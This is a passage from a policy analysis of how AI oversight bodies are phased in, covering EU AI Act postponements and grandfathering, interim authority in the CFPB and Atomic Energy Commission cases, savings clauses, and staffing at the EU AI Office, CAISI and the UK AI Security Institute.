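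Novelli and colleagues warned in 2024 that the Act's timetable left little room for the slow process of setting up new national agencies. They favoured a centre of AI specialists inside an existing regulator, such as the one for banking or telecoms, though they expected the centre to have trouble recruiting technical staff.

The delay mattered most for high-risk AI, which national authorities mainly supervise. Those duties were to start from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026), which took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The new date is 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Companies gained sixteen months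 in the first case and twelve in the second, compared with the original dates reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)*.

The Omnibus gives two main reasons for the postponement: technical standards and guidance were late, and so were the national authorities. Companies got more time partly because governments had not done their share of the preparation. Requiring companies to meet standards that did not exist would have been unreasonable, but the postponement sets an awkward precedent. Companies that had spent money to be ready for August 2026 gained nothing from it in the short run, while competitors that had waited saved the expense, so both have less reason to prepare early for the next deadline.

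The postponement also extended a lasting exemption to more systems, because the cut-off for high-risk systems, originally 2 August 2026, moved with the start date. A recruitment system first sold in November 2027 would have had to comply under the old text but may now never have to. Selling one copy before the cut-off is enough, since the European Union exempts every later unit of the same "type and model" as long as the design remains unchanged.

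The Commission originally proposed tying the start of the high-risk duties to the completion of the standards, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest start dates. The final law has only the fixed dates. A conditional date protects companies from duties they cannot yet meet, but they don't know when it will fall, and those that help write the standards may have little reason to hurry. A fixed date lets companies plan, but it may again arrive before the standards are ready.

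The Omnibus did not change the dates for general-purpose models. It also shows that the EU can set short deadlines. Its new ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent applied from 2 December 2026, little more than four months after the Omnibus took effect.

### Trucks, timber and chemicals

Economists have studied whether people in other industries hurry to act before a rule applies to them. The clearest example involving a fixed start date is the American market for heavy trucks. From 2007, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required new diesel engines to emit 90 percent less soot, which added several thousand dollars to the price of a truck. Trucks with older engines could stay on the road. In *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2018) checked monthly sales for purchases that buyers had brought forward. They found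 a spike in the months before the standard took effect and a slump of similar size afterwards.

According to industry figures, dealers in the United States sold about 284,000 of the heaviest trucks in 2006 and about 151,000 in 2007, a fall of 47 percent. The weaker economy caused part of the fall, so comparing the two years alone would exaggerate the rush to buy early. The matching spike and slump suggest that most early buyers would have bought a truck anyway, and that the rule mainly changed when they bought it. But trucks with the dirtier engines last for many years.

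Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, studied a rule that applied once an event had happened, whatever the date. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines, and an American landowner whose trees attract it may no longer be allowed to cut them. One colony could cost an owner up to $200,000 in lost timber. Using data on more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990, Lueck and Michael found that owners with many woodpeckers nearby were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them younger, than owners with few. Zhang (2004), in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, found that owners who knew or believed that woodpeckers lived within a mile were 25 percent more likely to cut.

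These owners were responding to a risk that might never have materialised, and they destroyed the habitat the law was meant to protect. This comparison is less reliable than the one for trucks because forests near woodpeckers may differ in other ways that affect logging, although both studies tried to account for this.

The third case shows how long grandfathering can last. When the US Toxic Substances Control Act took effect in 1977, about 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce. Makers of a new chemical had to notify the EPA before producing it, but the old ones could stay on the market unless the agency showed that they posed an unreasonable risk. The agency often lacked the data to show this, and it could require a company to produce the data only if it already had some evidence of risk or widespread exposure. *Chemical Regulation* (US Government Accountability Office, 2005) reported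 that the EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 and had restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals. Congress did not require the EPA to review the old chemicals systematically until 2016.

Nearly all of the 62,000 chemicals were in use for ordinary commercial reasons, so the figure is not evidence of a rush. The mistake drafters can learn from is that the American exemption had no end date. The EU avoided this mistake for old general-purpose models by setting an end date, but its exemption for high-risk systems resembles the American one.

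### Whether AI developers do the same

No study seems to have shown that AI developers bring releases forward to beat a regulatory deadline. The obvious case to check is the deadline of 2 August 2025, because a model released a day earlier had two more years to comply. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. If either company had cared much about the deadline, it would presumably have tried to launch a week sooner. Google did open its Deep Think reasoning mode to paying subscribers on 1 August, but releases were so frequent that summer that one was likely to fall just before the deadline by chance. In September 2025, Uuk noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter* that there were concerns about OpenAI's compliance over GPT-5, but those concerns are not evidence that the company hurried the release.

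This is weak evidence against rushing, because it rests on only a handful of launch dates. A proper test would, like the truck study, compare the number of releases around the deadline with the number expected from earlier months. It would also have to count new versions of old models, since the Commission's guidelines let a developer extend an exemption by continuing to improve an existing model. Frontier developers may release too few models for such a test to detect a rush unless it was very large.

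The incentive to release a model before the start date was also weaker than it looks. Many of the leading developers had signed the Code, so they had already promised to do much of what the law required, and nobody could enforce the duties for another year. Writing the required documents costs little compared with training a frontier model, and launching a month too early can embarrass a company in front of its customers.

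The start of enforcement in August 2026 gave developers even less reason to hurry. A model released in July had the same duties as one released in September, and the Commission could enforce them against both from 2 August. An enforcement date alone offers no lasting reward for an early release, but a grandfathering cut-off does, which matters to a drafter who wants to avoid a rush.

None of this offers much reassurance to someone drafting a stricter law. If developers needed a government's approval before each release, they could lose months of sales by missing the cut-off, and they might behave more like truck buyers. One remedy is to set the cut-off in the past, for instance on the day the government publishes its bill, so that companies learn of it too late to beat it. They would object that the rule had changed after they made their decisions. The objection has some force, but less than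 it would against a retroactive fine, because the law would only impose future duties on a product they still sell.

### The case for grace periods

The best argument for the EU's grace period is that neither companies nor the Commission were ready. The Code of Practice appeared on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties it explains began to apply. If the Commission could have fined companies in August, it would have punished some for failing to read, interpret and carry out a long technical document within weeks. An authority that brings a badly prepared first case may also lose in court and set a precedent that makes later cases harder. Talking to companies first lets the authority's staff learn how developers work before having to judge them.

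Grandfathering has a similar defence. A developer cannot go back and create training data records that it failed to keep in 2023, and forcing every old model to comply at once might remove useful products without making anyone much safer. Frontier models also become outdated faster than trucks or chemicals. Few customers are likely to be using Alder in its original form by August 2027, so the exemption should do less harm than the American one did, provided it does not extend to much stronger versions. Models that anyone can download are an exception, since copies can circulate for years.

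The counterargument is that a year is a long time for frontier models. AISI estimated in early 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was growing sixfold in twelve months. Even a grace period that seems short may therefore be long enough for models to gain abilities that none had when the legislature agreed to it. Companies also had longer to prepare than the three weeks suggest, because they had known the general content of their duties since the Act was adopted in 2024.

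Much of this disagreement disappears if the law sets a separate start date for each power. The case for waiting is strong for fines, which require settled standards and a fair procedure. It is much weaker for the power to ask questions, because a company can describe its security measures or list its recent incidents before any standard exists. An understaffed office would struggle to read all the answers, but it could start with the few developers whose models carry the greatest risk. The EU delayed both powers by one year. If it had delayed only the fines, the AI Office could have sent its August 2026 letters in autumn 2025, although it could have done little before August 2026 if a company refused to answer.

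## Deciding who holds the powers in the meantime

A legislature can let an oversight body question companies long before it can fine them, but someone has to sign the requests for information. If the body has no head or does not exist yet, the founding law has to give that job to another person or agency.

While a new body is being set up, governments have handled its powers in four ways. The old authority can carry on until the transfer date, as the US Army did with the atomic bomb in 1946. A minister or department can use the new body's powers on its behalf. The government can appoint an acting head until it makes a permanent appointment. Sometimes nobody holds the powers, usually because the drafters overlooked the gap or politicians could not agree on an appointment. If nobody holds the powers over frontier AI, each developer decides for itself, since the developers already have the models.

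The CFPB went through versions of all four in its first eighteen months, and judges were still dealing with the consequences years later.

### The Treasury secretary's share of the CFPB

Congress created the CFPB in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 to protect borrowers and bank customers. A single director was to run it, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Section 1066 authorised the Treasury secretary "to perform the functions of the Bureau under this part" until the Senate confirmed a director (codified text at FindLaw, *Interim authority of the Secretary*). The section also allowed the Treasury to provide administrative services, but only until the transfer date.

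The secretary's interim authority depended mostly on the words "under this part". The Congressional Research Service's *Limitations on the Secretary of the Treasury's Authority to Exercise the Powers* (2011) explains that they refer to subtitle F of the law's consumer-protection title, which moved existing powers from seven older agencies to the CFPB. The secretary could therefore use those powers once they moved, on 21 July 2011. But Congress had put the CFPB's new powers, which no federal regulator had clearly held before, in other subtitles that section 1066 did not mention. Inspecting a payday lender was not an administrative service either, so the new powers had to wait for a director.

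| Power | Until 21 July 2011 | After that date, without a director | With a director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make rules under 18 older consumer laws | Older agencies | Treasury secretary | Director |
| Examine banks with more than $10 billion in assets | Older agencies | Treasury secretary | Director |
| Continue the older agencies' lawsuits | Older agencies | Treasury secretary | Director |
| Regularly inspect payday lenders, mortgage brokers and other non-banks | Nobody at federal level | Nobody at federal level | Director |
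| Ban unfair, deceptive or abusive practices throughout consumer finance | Not yet in force | Nobody | Director |

Thorson and Coleman (2011), the inspectors general of the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, had reached the same conclusion that January. Two members of Congress had asked them whether the secretary's authority would end on the transfer date. They answered that only the administrative part would end then, and that the rest would last until the Senate confirmed a director. They also found that the secretary could not make any rules before the transfer date, although a confirmed director could have made some.

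The boundary between old and new powers was hard to draw. The Congressional Research Service noted that one older law already allowed rules against unfair or deceptive mortgage practices. The secretary could probably have used that law to ban a practice in the mortgage market, but not the same practice in student lending. The Service called its reading "not beyond debate" and expected that companies might sue over particular decisions.

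Treasury also had little written evidence of who was using the secretary's authority. Timothy Geithner, then Treasury secretary, had delegated it to Elizabeth Warren, at the time a law professor and special adviser, and to other officials. Treasury officials told Thorson and Coleman that, apart from standing orders, nobody had documented the delegation, and the department's general counsel said the law did not require documentation. This did little harm while the staff were mostly hiring and planning. It would have mattered more if Warren had ordered a bank to do something and the bank had asked for proof of her authority.

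Section 1066 also gave the CFPB's opponents a reason to keep the director's post empty. Large banks would get a federal consumer supervisor with or without a director, but payday lenders would escape regular federal inspection until the post was filled. In May 2011, 44 Republican senators announced that they would block any nominee unless Congress weakened the agency, for instance by replacing the director with a board. Under the Senate's rules at the time, 44 votes were enough to stop a confirmation. The power to inspect payday lenders had been in force since July 2010, but nobody could use it until January 2012.

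### An appointment in a three-day recess

The US Constitution lets the president fill vacancies without the Senate's consent while the Senate is in recess. In the winter of 2011–12, the Senate met for a few moments every Tuesday and Friday, planning to do no business, so that it would never formally be in recess for long. President Obama considered the Senate to be in recess despite these meetings, and on 4 January 2012 he appointed Richard Cordray as the CFPB's first director, along with three members of the National Labor Relations Board. The CFPB launched its supervision of non-banks the next day.

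Noel Canning, a soft-drinks distributor that had lost a case before the labour board, argued that the board's new members had no right to decide it. In *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014), the Supreme Court accepted much of the government's argument. It agreed that a president may make recess appointments during a break within a Senate session as well as between sessions, and may fill posts that were vacant before the break began.

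The government lost on the length of the break. The Court held that the Senate is in session when it says it is, provided that its own rules allow it to do business. The Senate had shown that it could do business at the supposedly empty meetings by passing a bill at one of them, on 23 December. The justices therefore counted only the three days between two meetings, which they ruled too short. They set ten days as the normal minimum, with an exception for very unusual circumstances, because they had found no earlier appointment in a shorter break within a session. Without the three appointees, the labour board had too few valid members to act, so its order against Noel Canning was void.

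Cordray's appointment had the same defect, although the ruling did not directly concern him. The CFPB's *Ratification of Bureau Actions* (2020) conceded that his recess appointment "was not constitutionally proper". He had run the agency under that appointment for eighteen months and had issued major mortgage rules in January 2013.

### How ratification rescued the CFPB

The CFPB had tried to fix the problem before the Supreme Court ruled. The Senate confirmed Cordray in July 2013, after a lower court had ruled against the labour board. Six weeks later he signed the CFPB's four-sentence *Notice of Ratification* (2013). He maintained that the earlier actions had been lawful, but adopted all of them again "to avoid any possible uncertainty".

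The most important test of this notice involved Chance Gordon, a California lawyer who had sold mortgage help to homeowners in financial trouble. Some of the advertising looked like government mail. The CFPB sued in July 2012 and won in June 2013, a month before the Senate confirmed Cordray, so the agency had no validly appointed director the whole time the case was in the trial court. The judge ordered Gordon to pay $11.4 million.

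The appeal went to the federal court for the western states. In the Ninth Circuit's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Gordon* (2016), two of the three judges upheld the finding against Gordon, reasoning in these steps:

1. The executive branch has an interest in enforcing federal law, and a defective appointment does not remove it. The court could therefore hear the case.
2. Courts treat ratification much as they treat a business owner who approves an employee's unauthorised contract. The owner must have been able to make the contract both when the employee signed it and when approving it.
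3. The owner in this comparison was the CFPB. Congress had given the agency the power to sue, and it had that power in 2012 as well as in 2013.
4. Cordray was validly in office when signing the notice and could approve the lawsuit for the agency.

The majority also relied on an earlier case in which a court had accepted a new commission's approval of its predecessor's lawsuit, even if the approval was only a "rubberstamp".

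Judge Ikuta dissented, arguing that the agency had no executive power to sue while it lacked a properly appointed director. The Cato Institute (2016), a libertarian research organisation, objected that ratification could not authorise the CFPB to use newly created powers before the time Congress had set. The objection is serious because part of the case against Gordon rested on the new prohibition of deceptive practices, and section 1066 withheld the new powers until there was a director. In effect, the majority treated the agency as having a power even when nobody could use it. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Gordon v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it.

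Ratification did not save the whole judgment. The $11.4 million judgment against Gordon covered money that customers had paid since January 2010, before Dodd-Frank existed. The Ninth Circuit sent the amount back to the trial judge because the CFPB may have collected for a period before the relevant law applied. A later official can ratify an earlier decision, but that does not make a legal duty start earlier.

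The Ninth Circuit extended its approach in *CFPB v. Seila Law* (2021). The Supreme Court had found a different flaw in the CFPB, an unconstitutional limit on the president's power to dismiss the director. A new director then ratified an old demand for information. The Ninth Circuit accepted the ratification because the flaw concerned the director, not the agency itself, and it rejected the argument that the ratification had come too late. But ratification can come too late. In 1994 the Supreme Court dismissed an appeal by the Federal Election Commission because the official who had to authorise it did so only after the filing deadline.

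Ratification is a useful fallback for an AI regulator, but a poor thing to rely on. Gordon's case lasted five years from the first complaint to the Supreme Court's refusal to hear it. A frontier developer has much better lawyers than Gordon had, and the model at issue would be long out of date after five years.

### The Army's last five months with the bomb

The Atomic Energy Commission had an easier start because the old authority kept control until a fixed moment. For the last five months of 1946, the Army's Manhattan District, under General Leslie Groves, went on producing uranium and plutonium, running the weapons laboratory and guarding the bombs. President Truman appointed the five commissioners in late October, and they spent the rest of the year visiting the sites and preparing for the handover. At midnight on 31 December, an executive order transferred the plants, bombs and contracts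 to the commission, along with about 4,000 civilian officials. Some 38,000 contractor employees kept the same jobs, now working for the commission instead of the Army.

These commissioners were also recess appointees. The Senate was clearly in recess, because it had gone home at the beginning of August and did not return until January. The commissioners ran the programme for more than three months before the Senate confirmed them, and the validity of their decisions never became an issue the way it did for Cordray's.

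Keeping the old authority in place has drawbacks. Groves had little reason to start long projects that the commissioners might cancel, and uncertainty about the future made it harder for the Los Alamos laboratory to keep its scientists. But a cautious caretaker is much better than none when the material is dangerous, and the Army at least knew where everything was.

A designer of an AI body can copy the fixed handover and the early appointment of successors. The rest is harder to copy, because the Army owned the plants and bombs, while private companies own the leading AI models. Letting CAISI or the British AI Security Institute remain the authority in the meantime would preserve its expertise but would not give anyone the power to stop a release.

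### Savings clauses

The old authority's decisions should not lapse when it loses its powers. A savings clause prevents this. Congress wrote a typical one in 1974, when it split the Atomic Energy Commission into a research agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Section 301 of the Energy Reorganization Act covers all "orders, determinations, rules, regulations, permits, contracts, certificates, licenses, and privileges" that were in effect at the time and concerned the functions Congress was moving. These "shall continue in effect according to their terms" until the new body, a court or another authorised official changes or revokes them. Further subsections let unfinished proceedings and lawsuits continue.

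The clause preserves only what it lists. Licences were on the list, so the operator of a nuclear reactor did not have to apply for a new one in 1975. "According to their terms" means that a permit with two years left still had two years left. The final part lets the new body replace the old rules by the normal procedure.

Dodd-Frank had a similar provision. As Thorson and Coleman described it, the CFPB could enforce the older agencies' consumer-protection orders against large banks and take those agencies' place in court.

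The example of the invented Frontier AI Act shows why an AI law needs such a clause. Suppose that in December 2027 the country's telecoms regulator orders a developer to hand over the records of an incident by 15 January. On 1 January the regulator's AI team moves to the new AI Agency. Without a savings clause, the developer could argue that the order lapsed when the regulator lost its authority. The clause lets the agency take over the order and keeps the deadline in force, although the agency still cannot fine anyone until March.

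Dodd-Frank needed section 1066 as well as a savings clause, because a savings clause does not determine who may use the new body's own powers. The wording of section 1066 caused most of the problems.

### Acting heads and the US Vacancies Act

American law makes it difficult to fill the gap with an acting head when an agency is new. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 lets the president choose a temporary replacement for most officials who need Senate confirmation. It applies when the previous holder of the post has died, resigned or become unable to serve. A new agency's first director has no predecessor. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the president therefore probably could not have used the Act to fill the CFPB director's post for the first time.

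Later vacancies come under the Act, which limits who can serve as an acting official and for how long. The acting official must be the vacant post's "first assistant", a Senate-confirmed official from elsewhere in the government, or a senior employee who has worked at the agency for at least 90 of the preceding 365 days. Acting officials can normally serve for 210 days, with extra time at the start of a presidency and while the Senate considers a nominee. The president's nominee for the permanent job usually cannot also be the acting official. The Act does not apply to members of the multi-member commissions that run independent agencies, so a commission for AI could lose its quorum and have no acting members to restore it. The Act also does not cover posts that need no Senate confirmation, such as the director of CAISI, a post now held by an acting director.

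If someone serves in breach of the Act and uses a power that belongs exclusively to the vacant post, the decision has no legal force and nobody may ratify it later. Ratification, which worked for Cordray, would therefore fail. In 2021 a federal judge in California set aside a Homeland Security rule on investor visas because the acting secretary responsible for it had held the post unlawfully. The judge ruled that a later secretary's ratification had not cured the defect.

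A founding law can avoid the first-holder problem with its own appointment clause. When Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, it let the president temporarily fill the new posts during a twelve-month transition with officials the Senate had already confirmed for other jobs. An AI law could do the same, but it should specify whether its clause replaces the Vacancies Act or adds to it. Dodd-Frank left this unclear. It made the CFPB's deputy director the acting director in the director's absence. When Cordray resigned in November 2017, the deputy claimed the job under that provision, while President Trump gave it to the White House budget director, Mick Mulvaney, under the Vacancies Act. Both claimed to run the agency until a judge sided with the president.

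### Interim powers for British ministers

The most developed UK proposal for interim powers over frontier AI would give them to ministers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), written with academics from Oxford and elsewhere, predicted that setting up a new regulator would take several years. Until then, Parliament could let secretaries of state penalise companies that break binding AI safety rules. The AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) would supply the evidence but would not become a regulator. The paper warned against politicising enforcement.

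British ministers already have comparable powers in another field. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a minister can block the purchase of a sensitive company. If a buyer fails to comply, the minister can fine it up to 5 percent of its worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher. Government officials do the analysis, and a company that objects can go to court.

Leaving powers with the old authorities would achieve little in Britain. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) explains that successive governments told existing regulators to supervise AI where people use it, such as in medicine or finance, and avoided regulating the development of frontier models. It proposes a flexible regulator to regulate that development. No British body has a power over frontier development that a minister could use temporarily, so a clause modelled on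 section 1066, which covers only inherited powers, would give the minister almost nothing. Parliament would have to create the new powers and assign them to the minister in the same law. It has done neither, because the AI bill that the government promised in 2024 has not arrived.

The evidence arrangement could also weaken companies' trust in the testing institute, which the Tony Blair Institute wanted to keep out of enforcement to preserve that trust. A company that shares a model voluntarily may become more guarded if the test results could lead to a fine, even if another body imposes it. A legal duty to provide access, at least for the tests that might lead to penalties, would remedy this. The testing institute could then keep its voluntary research separate.

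According to the paper, fines have limited influence on companies' behaviour, and Britain alone would find it hard to block a release worldwide. The paper still supported having enforcement powers, partly to show developers that compliance matters. Its contributors included people from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, who did not necessarily endorse every recommendation.

### A political caretaker or an empty office

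The main objection to letting a minister hold the powers temporarily is that a minister has other aims. The government may want an AI company to build a data centre, supply its armed forces or stop criticising the prime minister, so it may go easy on a company it favours or threaten one it dislikes. Selective enforcement in the first year can also damage the new regulator's reputation before it opens.

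The CFPB's later history shows that a caretaker can also do very little. As acting director, Mulvaney requested no new money for one quarter of 2018 from the Federal Reserve, which funds the agency, and ran the agency on its reserves. In February 2025 another White House budget director, Russell Vought, became acting director and told staff to stop nearly all their work. Both men ran an agency that had existed for years, rather than one that had yet to start, but a minister with interim powers over AI would be just as free to leave them unused.

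The reply is that leaving an office empty prevents political interference but protects nobody. The CFPB had no director between July 2011 and January 2012, and it inspected no payday lenders in that time. If a frontier model starts breaking into hospital computer systems during the gap, a minister with interim powers can order its developer to restrict access, even if that minister may be biased. Without any interim authority, the developer alone would decide whether to restrict access, and it has a larger financial interest in the outcome than most ministers.

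This reply does not cover a hostile caretaker, who can drop lawsuits, settle cases cheaply or drive away staff, and the permanent head may be unable to undo the damage. Leaving the office empty at least avoids that damage. The comparison also depends on how independent the permanent body will be. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, and DIGIT belongs to a department whose head the governor of New York appoints. A caretaker from the same government would make less difference in those places than in a country planning a regulator independent of ministers.

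On balance, some interim authority is better than none for powers that a government may need urgently, such as demanding records or temporarily restricting a dangerous model. Fines can usually wait, since the company will still exist in a year, and favouritism would do the most harm in decisions about fines. If drafters want fines to be available before the new body is ready, they could require the minister to ask a court to impose them.

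The stand-off over the CFPB adds a political reason for this choice. If powers stay unused until the legislature confirms a director, opponents can weaken the law just by refusing to confirm anyone. Interim authority removes much of that incentive. But it also makes the government less eager to appoint a permanent head, since a minister who has the powers may want to keep them. The Tony Blair Institute mentions a British body for data ethics that was supposed to become independent of its department and never did. An expiry date would push the minister to make an appointment, but if the powers then lapsed altogether, opponents would again have a reason to wait. It would be better for the powers to pass to another named official outside the minister's department.

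### A drafting checklist

The Dodd-Frank contents list that GPO (2011), the US government's printer, published has separate headings for the transfer date, savings provisions, staff, interim authority and oversight of the transition. A drafter of an AI law could start with those headings and check the following points:

- Make a table of every power in the bill, old and new, and write down who may use it on each date. Any blank cell should be deliberate.
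- Give interim authority by naming the powers. A reference to "this part" can leave some of them out, especially if another committee later moves a section.
- Assign the authority to a post and name a substitute, in case the post is vacant or its holder has a conflict of interest.
- Require the interim authority to put every delegation in writing and publish it before anyone uses it.
- Provide for the new body's first head to be an acting one, and explain how this fits with general laws on vacancies.
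- For a board, specify how many members it needs to act and who decides if it has too few.
- List what the savings clause keeps alive, including orders to produce documents, unfinished investigations and promises of confidentiality.
- Let the permanent head ratify interim decisions one by one, within a fixed time and after looking at the file. A court may accept a rubber stamp, but a real review also catches mistakes.
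- Set an end date for the interim authority, and name who takes over if the permanent body is not ready.

Before the bill goes to a vote, the drafter can have a lawyer identify who could validly sign an emergency order if a serious incident occurred on the enactment date, the transfer date or the day before enforcement begins.

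## Hiring and funding the body before it has powers

An official who can lawfully sign an emergency order also needs staff who can tell whether a model is dangerous enough to justify one. On its first day, an AI oversight body needs at least a head, evaluators who can test frontier models, lawyers, secure computers, and access to the models. A government can start work on all of these before the body has any powers, but some take much longer than others.

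Leaders and specialists often take the longest to hire. The CFPB waited three years for a confirmed director. Applications for a lead scientific adviser to guide the EU AI Office's evaluations closed in December 2024, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The European Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, nineteen months later, at the end of July 2026, days before the enforcement powers began. The UK AI Security Institute, which hired unusually fast, needed about two years to reach 90 technical staff.

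Lawyers are easier to find, since governments already employ many who have handled competition or consumer cases. Lawfare notes that the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, had years of competition enforcement experience to draw on. It also had more staff than the AI Office.

Until the law compels AI companies to share their models, an oversight body can get access only if they agree. The American institute that later became CAISI signed its first access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, about ten months after the government announced the institute. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Anthropic offered its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in 2026. The AI Office could not require access to any model until August 2026.

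Planners can easily forget that testers need secure computing to store dangerous results, such as a working method of attack, and sometimes the model itself. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that a body with early access to every laboratory's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Building a secure facility and vetting the people who use it can easily take a year. Borrowing an intelligence agency's facility is quicker, but the Council also warns against letting the body turn into a branch of the intelligence services.

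### CAISSI's year without a settled head

CAISI has been short of both money and leadership. It gets $10 million a year. In April 2026 a new director lost the job within days, according to ABC News. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Since then the head of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has also been acting director.

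The White House has taken a larger part in running CAISSI, which formally still belongs to the Commerce Department. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news website The Information, reported in October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, around the time CAISSI's first director took the job and left, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage it. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November, two former government officials said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

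It has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress started asking why. Critics worry that the White House might politicise decisions about cybersecurity or biological weapons, and that officials might change or play down findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result. But outsiders can check little while the reports stay unpublished, and an informal reporting line makes it hard to know who could overrule a tester.

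Defenders of the arrangement reply that closeness to the president could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department was a reason to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to where the administration makes its decisions on AI. The argument has some merit, since a testing body can find a serious danger and change nothing if nobody in power listens to it, and the British institute owes much of its growth to support from prime ministers. But CAISSI's budget was still $10 million in November, seven months after Kratsios and Cairncross received their invitation.

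OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more funding and support. The request may be sincere, but a developer also has reasons to prefer a federal tester without regulatory powers over a regulator.

Publishing results would address much of the concern about independence without moving CAISSI away from the White House. A founding law could require the body to release a summary of each test within a fixed time, leave out only details that would help an attacker, and record any change requested by officials outside the testing team.

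### Why London hired faster than Brussels

The EU AI Office had a law to enforce, but recruitment lagged behind the Commission's announcements. Euronews (2024) reported that in February 2024 the Commission expected to need about 100 people, 80 recruited from elsewhere and 20 transferred from within. The Commission had not planned extra money for them in the EU's 2021–2027 budget. By May it was promising that the office would have more than 140 staff when it began work in June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024).

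That December, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wrote in European Business Review that the office had only about 85 staff, around 30 of them working on the AI Act. The office had passed 125 by autumn 2025 and 140 by the middle of 2026. It therefore reached the size promised for its opening about two years late, unless the Commission counted staff differently in 2024.

The unit that evaluates frontier models is much smaller than the office as a whole. Stan put its staff at 36 when the powers began, while the Commission told Parliament that its AI safety unit had more than 40, mostly with technical backgrounds. The two counts may come from different dates. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the office was adding 38 people as enforcement started. Some of them may be filling the 53 extra posts that Bertuzzi (2025),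 in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, linked to new duties elsewhere in the Act. In late September the New York Times, as summarised by Uuk, reported that the safety unit still had about 40 people and found that limits on staff and money had hampered enforcement.

The AI Office struggles to hire partly because of pay. Transformer found job postings there with salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, lightly taxed. That is good pay in most European professions, but technical staff at leading AI companies can earn over a million dollars a year. The EU's rigid pay scales leave little room to negotiate, and hiring takes several months, so some applicants accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must also be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Few Europeans have the right skills, and many who do would rather work in the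 United States, London or Paris than in Brussels.

The UK AI Security Institute started in 2023 with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. By August 2025 it had about 250 staff, including 90 in technical jobs. It can pay more than the civil service normally does and hires people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. Its senior recruits included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. At least two people left the AI Office for the British institute in 2025.

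Political support and freedom over pay explain the difference between the British institute and CAISSI better than the British institute's lack of a founding statute. CAISSI has no statute giving it regulatory powers either, and it has about an eighth of the money. The British institute's job is also easier to recruit for, because researchers can study the most capable models without having to build cases against the companies that make them. The drawback of having no founding statute is that a later government could cut the institute's budget or change its purpose without repealing anything.

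A government that intends to pass a law can combine the two approaches by building a testing team inside an existing department while Parliament debates, then using the law to give the team's successor a permanent budget and powers. Ireland left itself much less time. The Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime 'challenging'* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the country's national AI office, which was meant to coordinate 13 authorities from August, had a skeleton staff, no chief executive and no statute.

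### Forty-three weeks for a twelve-week approval

When companies need a regulator's permission, a staff shortage delays safe projects as well as dangerous ones. England's Building Safety Regulator, which Parliament created after the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people, is a well-documented example. Since October 2023, anyone building a residential tower in England has needed its approval before construction starts, a stage known as gateway 2.

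An official told the House of Lords, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that the two-year programme to set up the regulator had won an award and received a green rating at its final review. But the official added that some of the detailed legislation had come late, so staff had sometimes prepared without knowing the final rules.

The law allows 12 weeks for a decision on a new tower, but in August 2025 the median approval took 43 weeks (Housing Today, 2026). That December, a Lords committee called the delays "unacceptable" (Tuahene, 2025). The next table uses figures that the Building Safety Regulator (2026) published for April to June 2026.

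| | New towers and conversions | Repairs to outside walls | Work inside existing towers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New applications | 57 | 103 | 517 |
| Decisions | 37 | 85 | 237 |
| Invalid or withdrawn | 17 | 12 | 299 |
| Still in progress | 138 | 342 | 952 |
| Median approval time, weeks | 22 | 35 | 28 |
| Legal limit, weeks | 12 | 8 | 8 |

Dividing the number of open cases by the number closed each week gives a rough forecast of how long a new case will take. The regulator closed 687 cases in those thirteen weeks, or about 53 a week, and had 1,432 open. At that rate, a new application would take about 27 weeks, which fits the official medians well.

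The regulator received 677 applications in the same period, slightly fewer than it closed, so the queue stopped growing but barely shrank. Nearly half of the closed cases were invalid or withdrawn, and some of those applicants will presumably apply again. To get back within the legal limits, the regulator would have to close cases much faster than new ones arrive until it had cleared the old ones.

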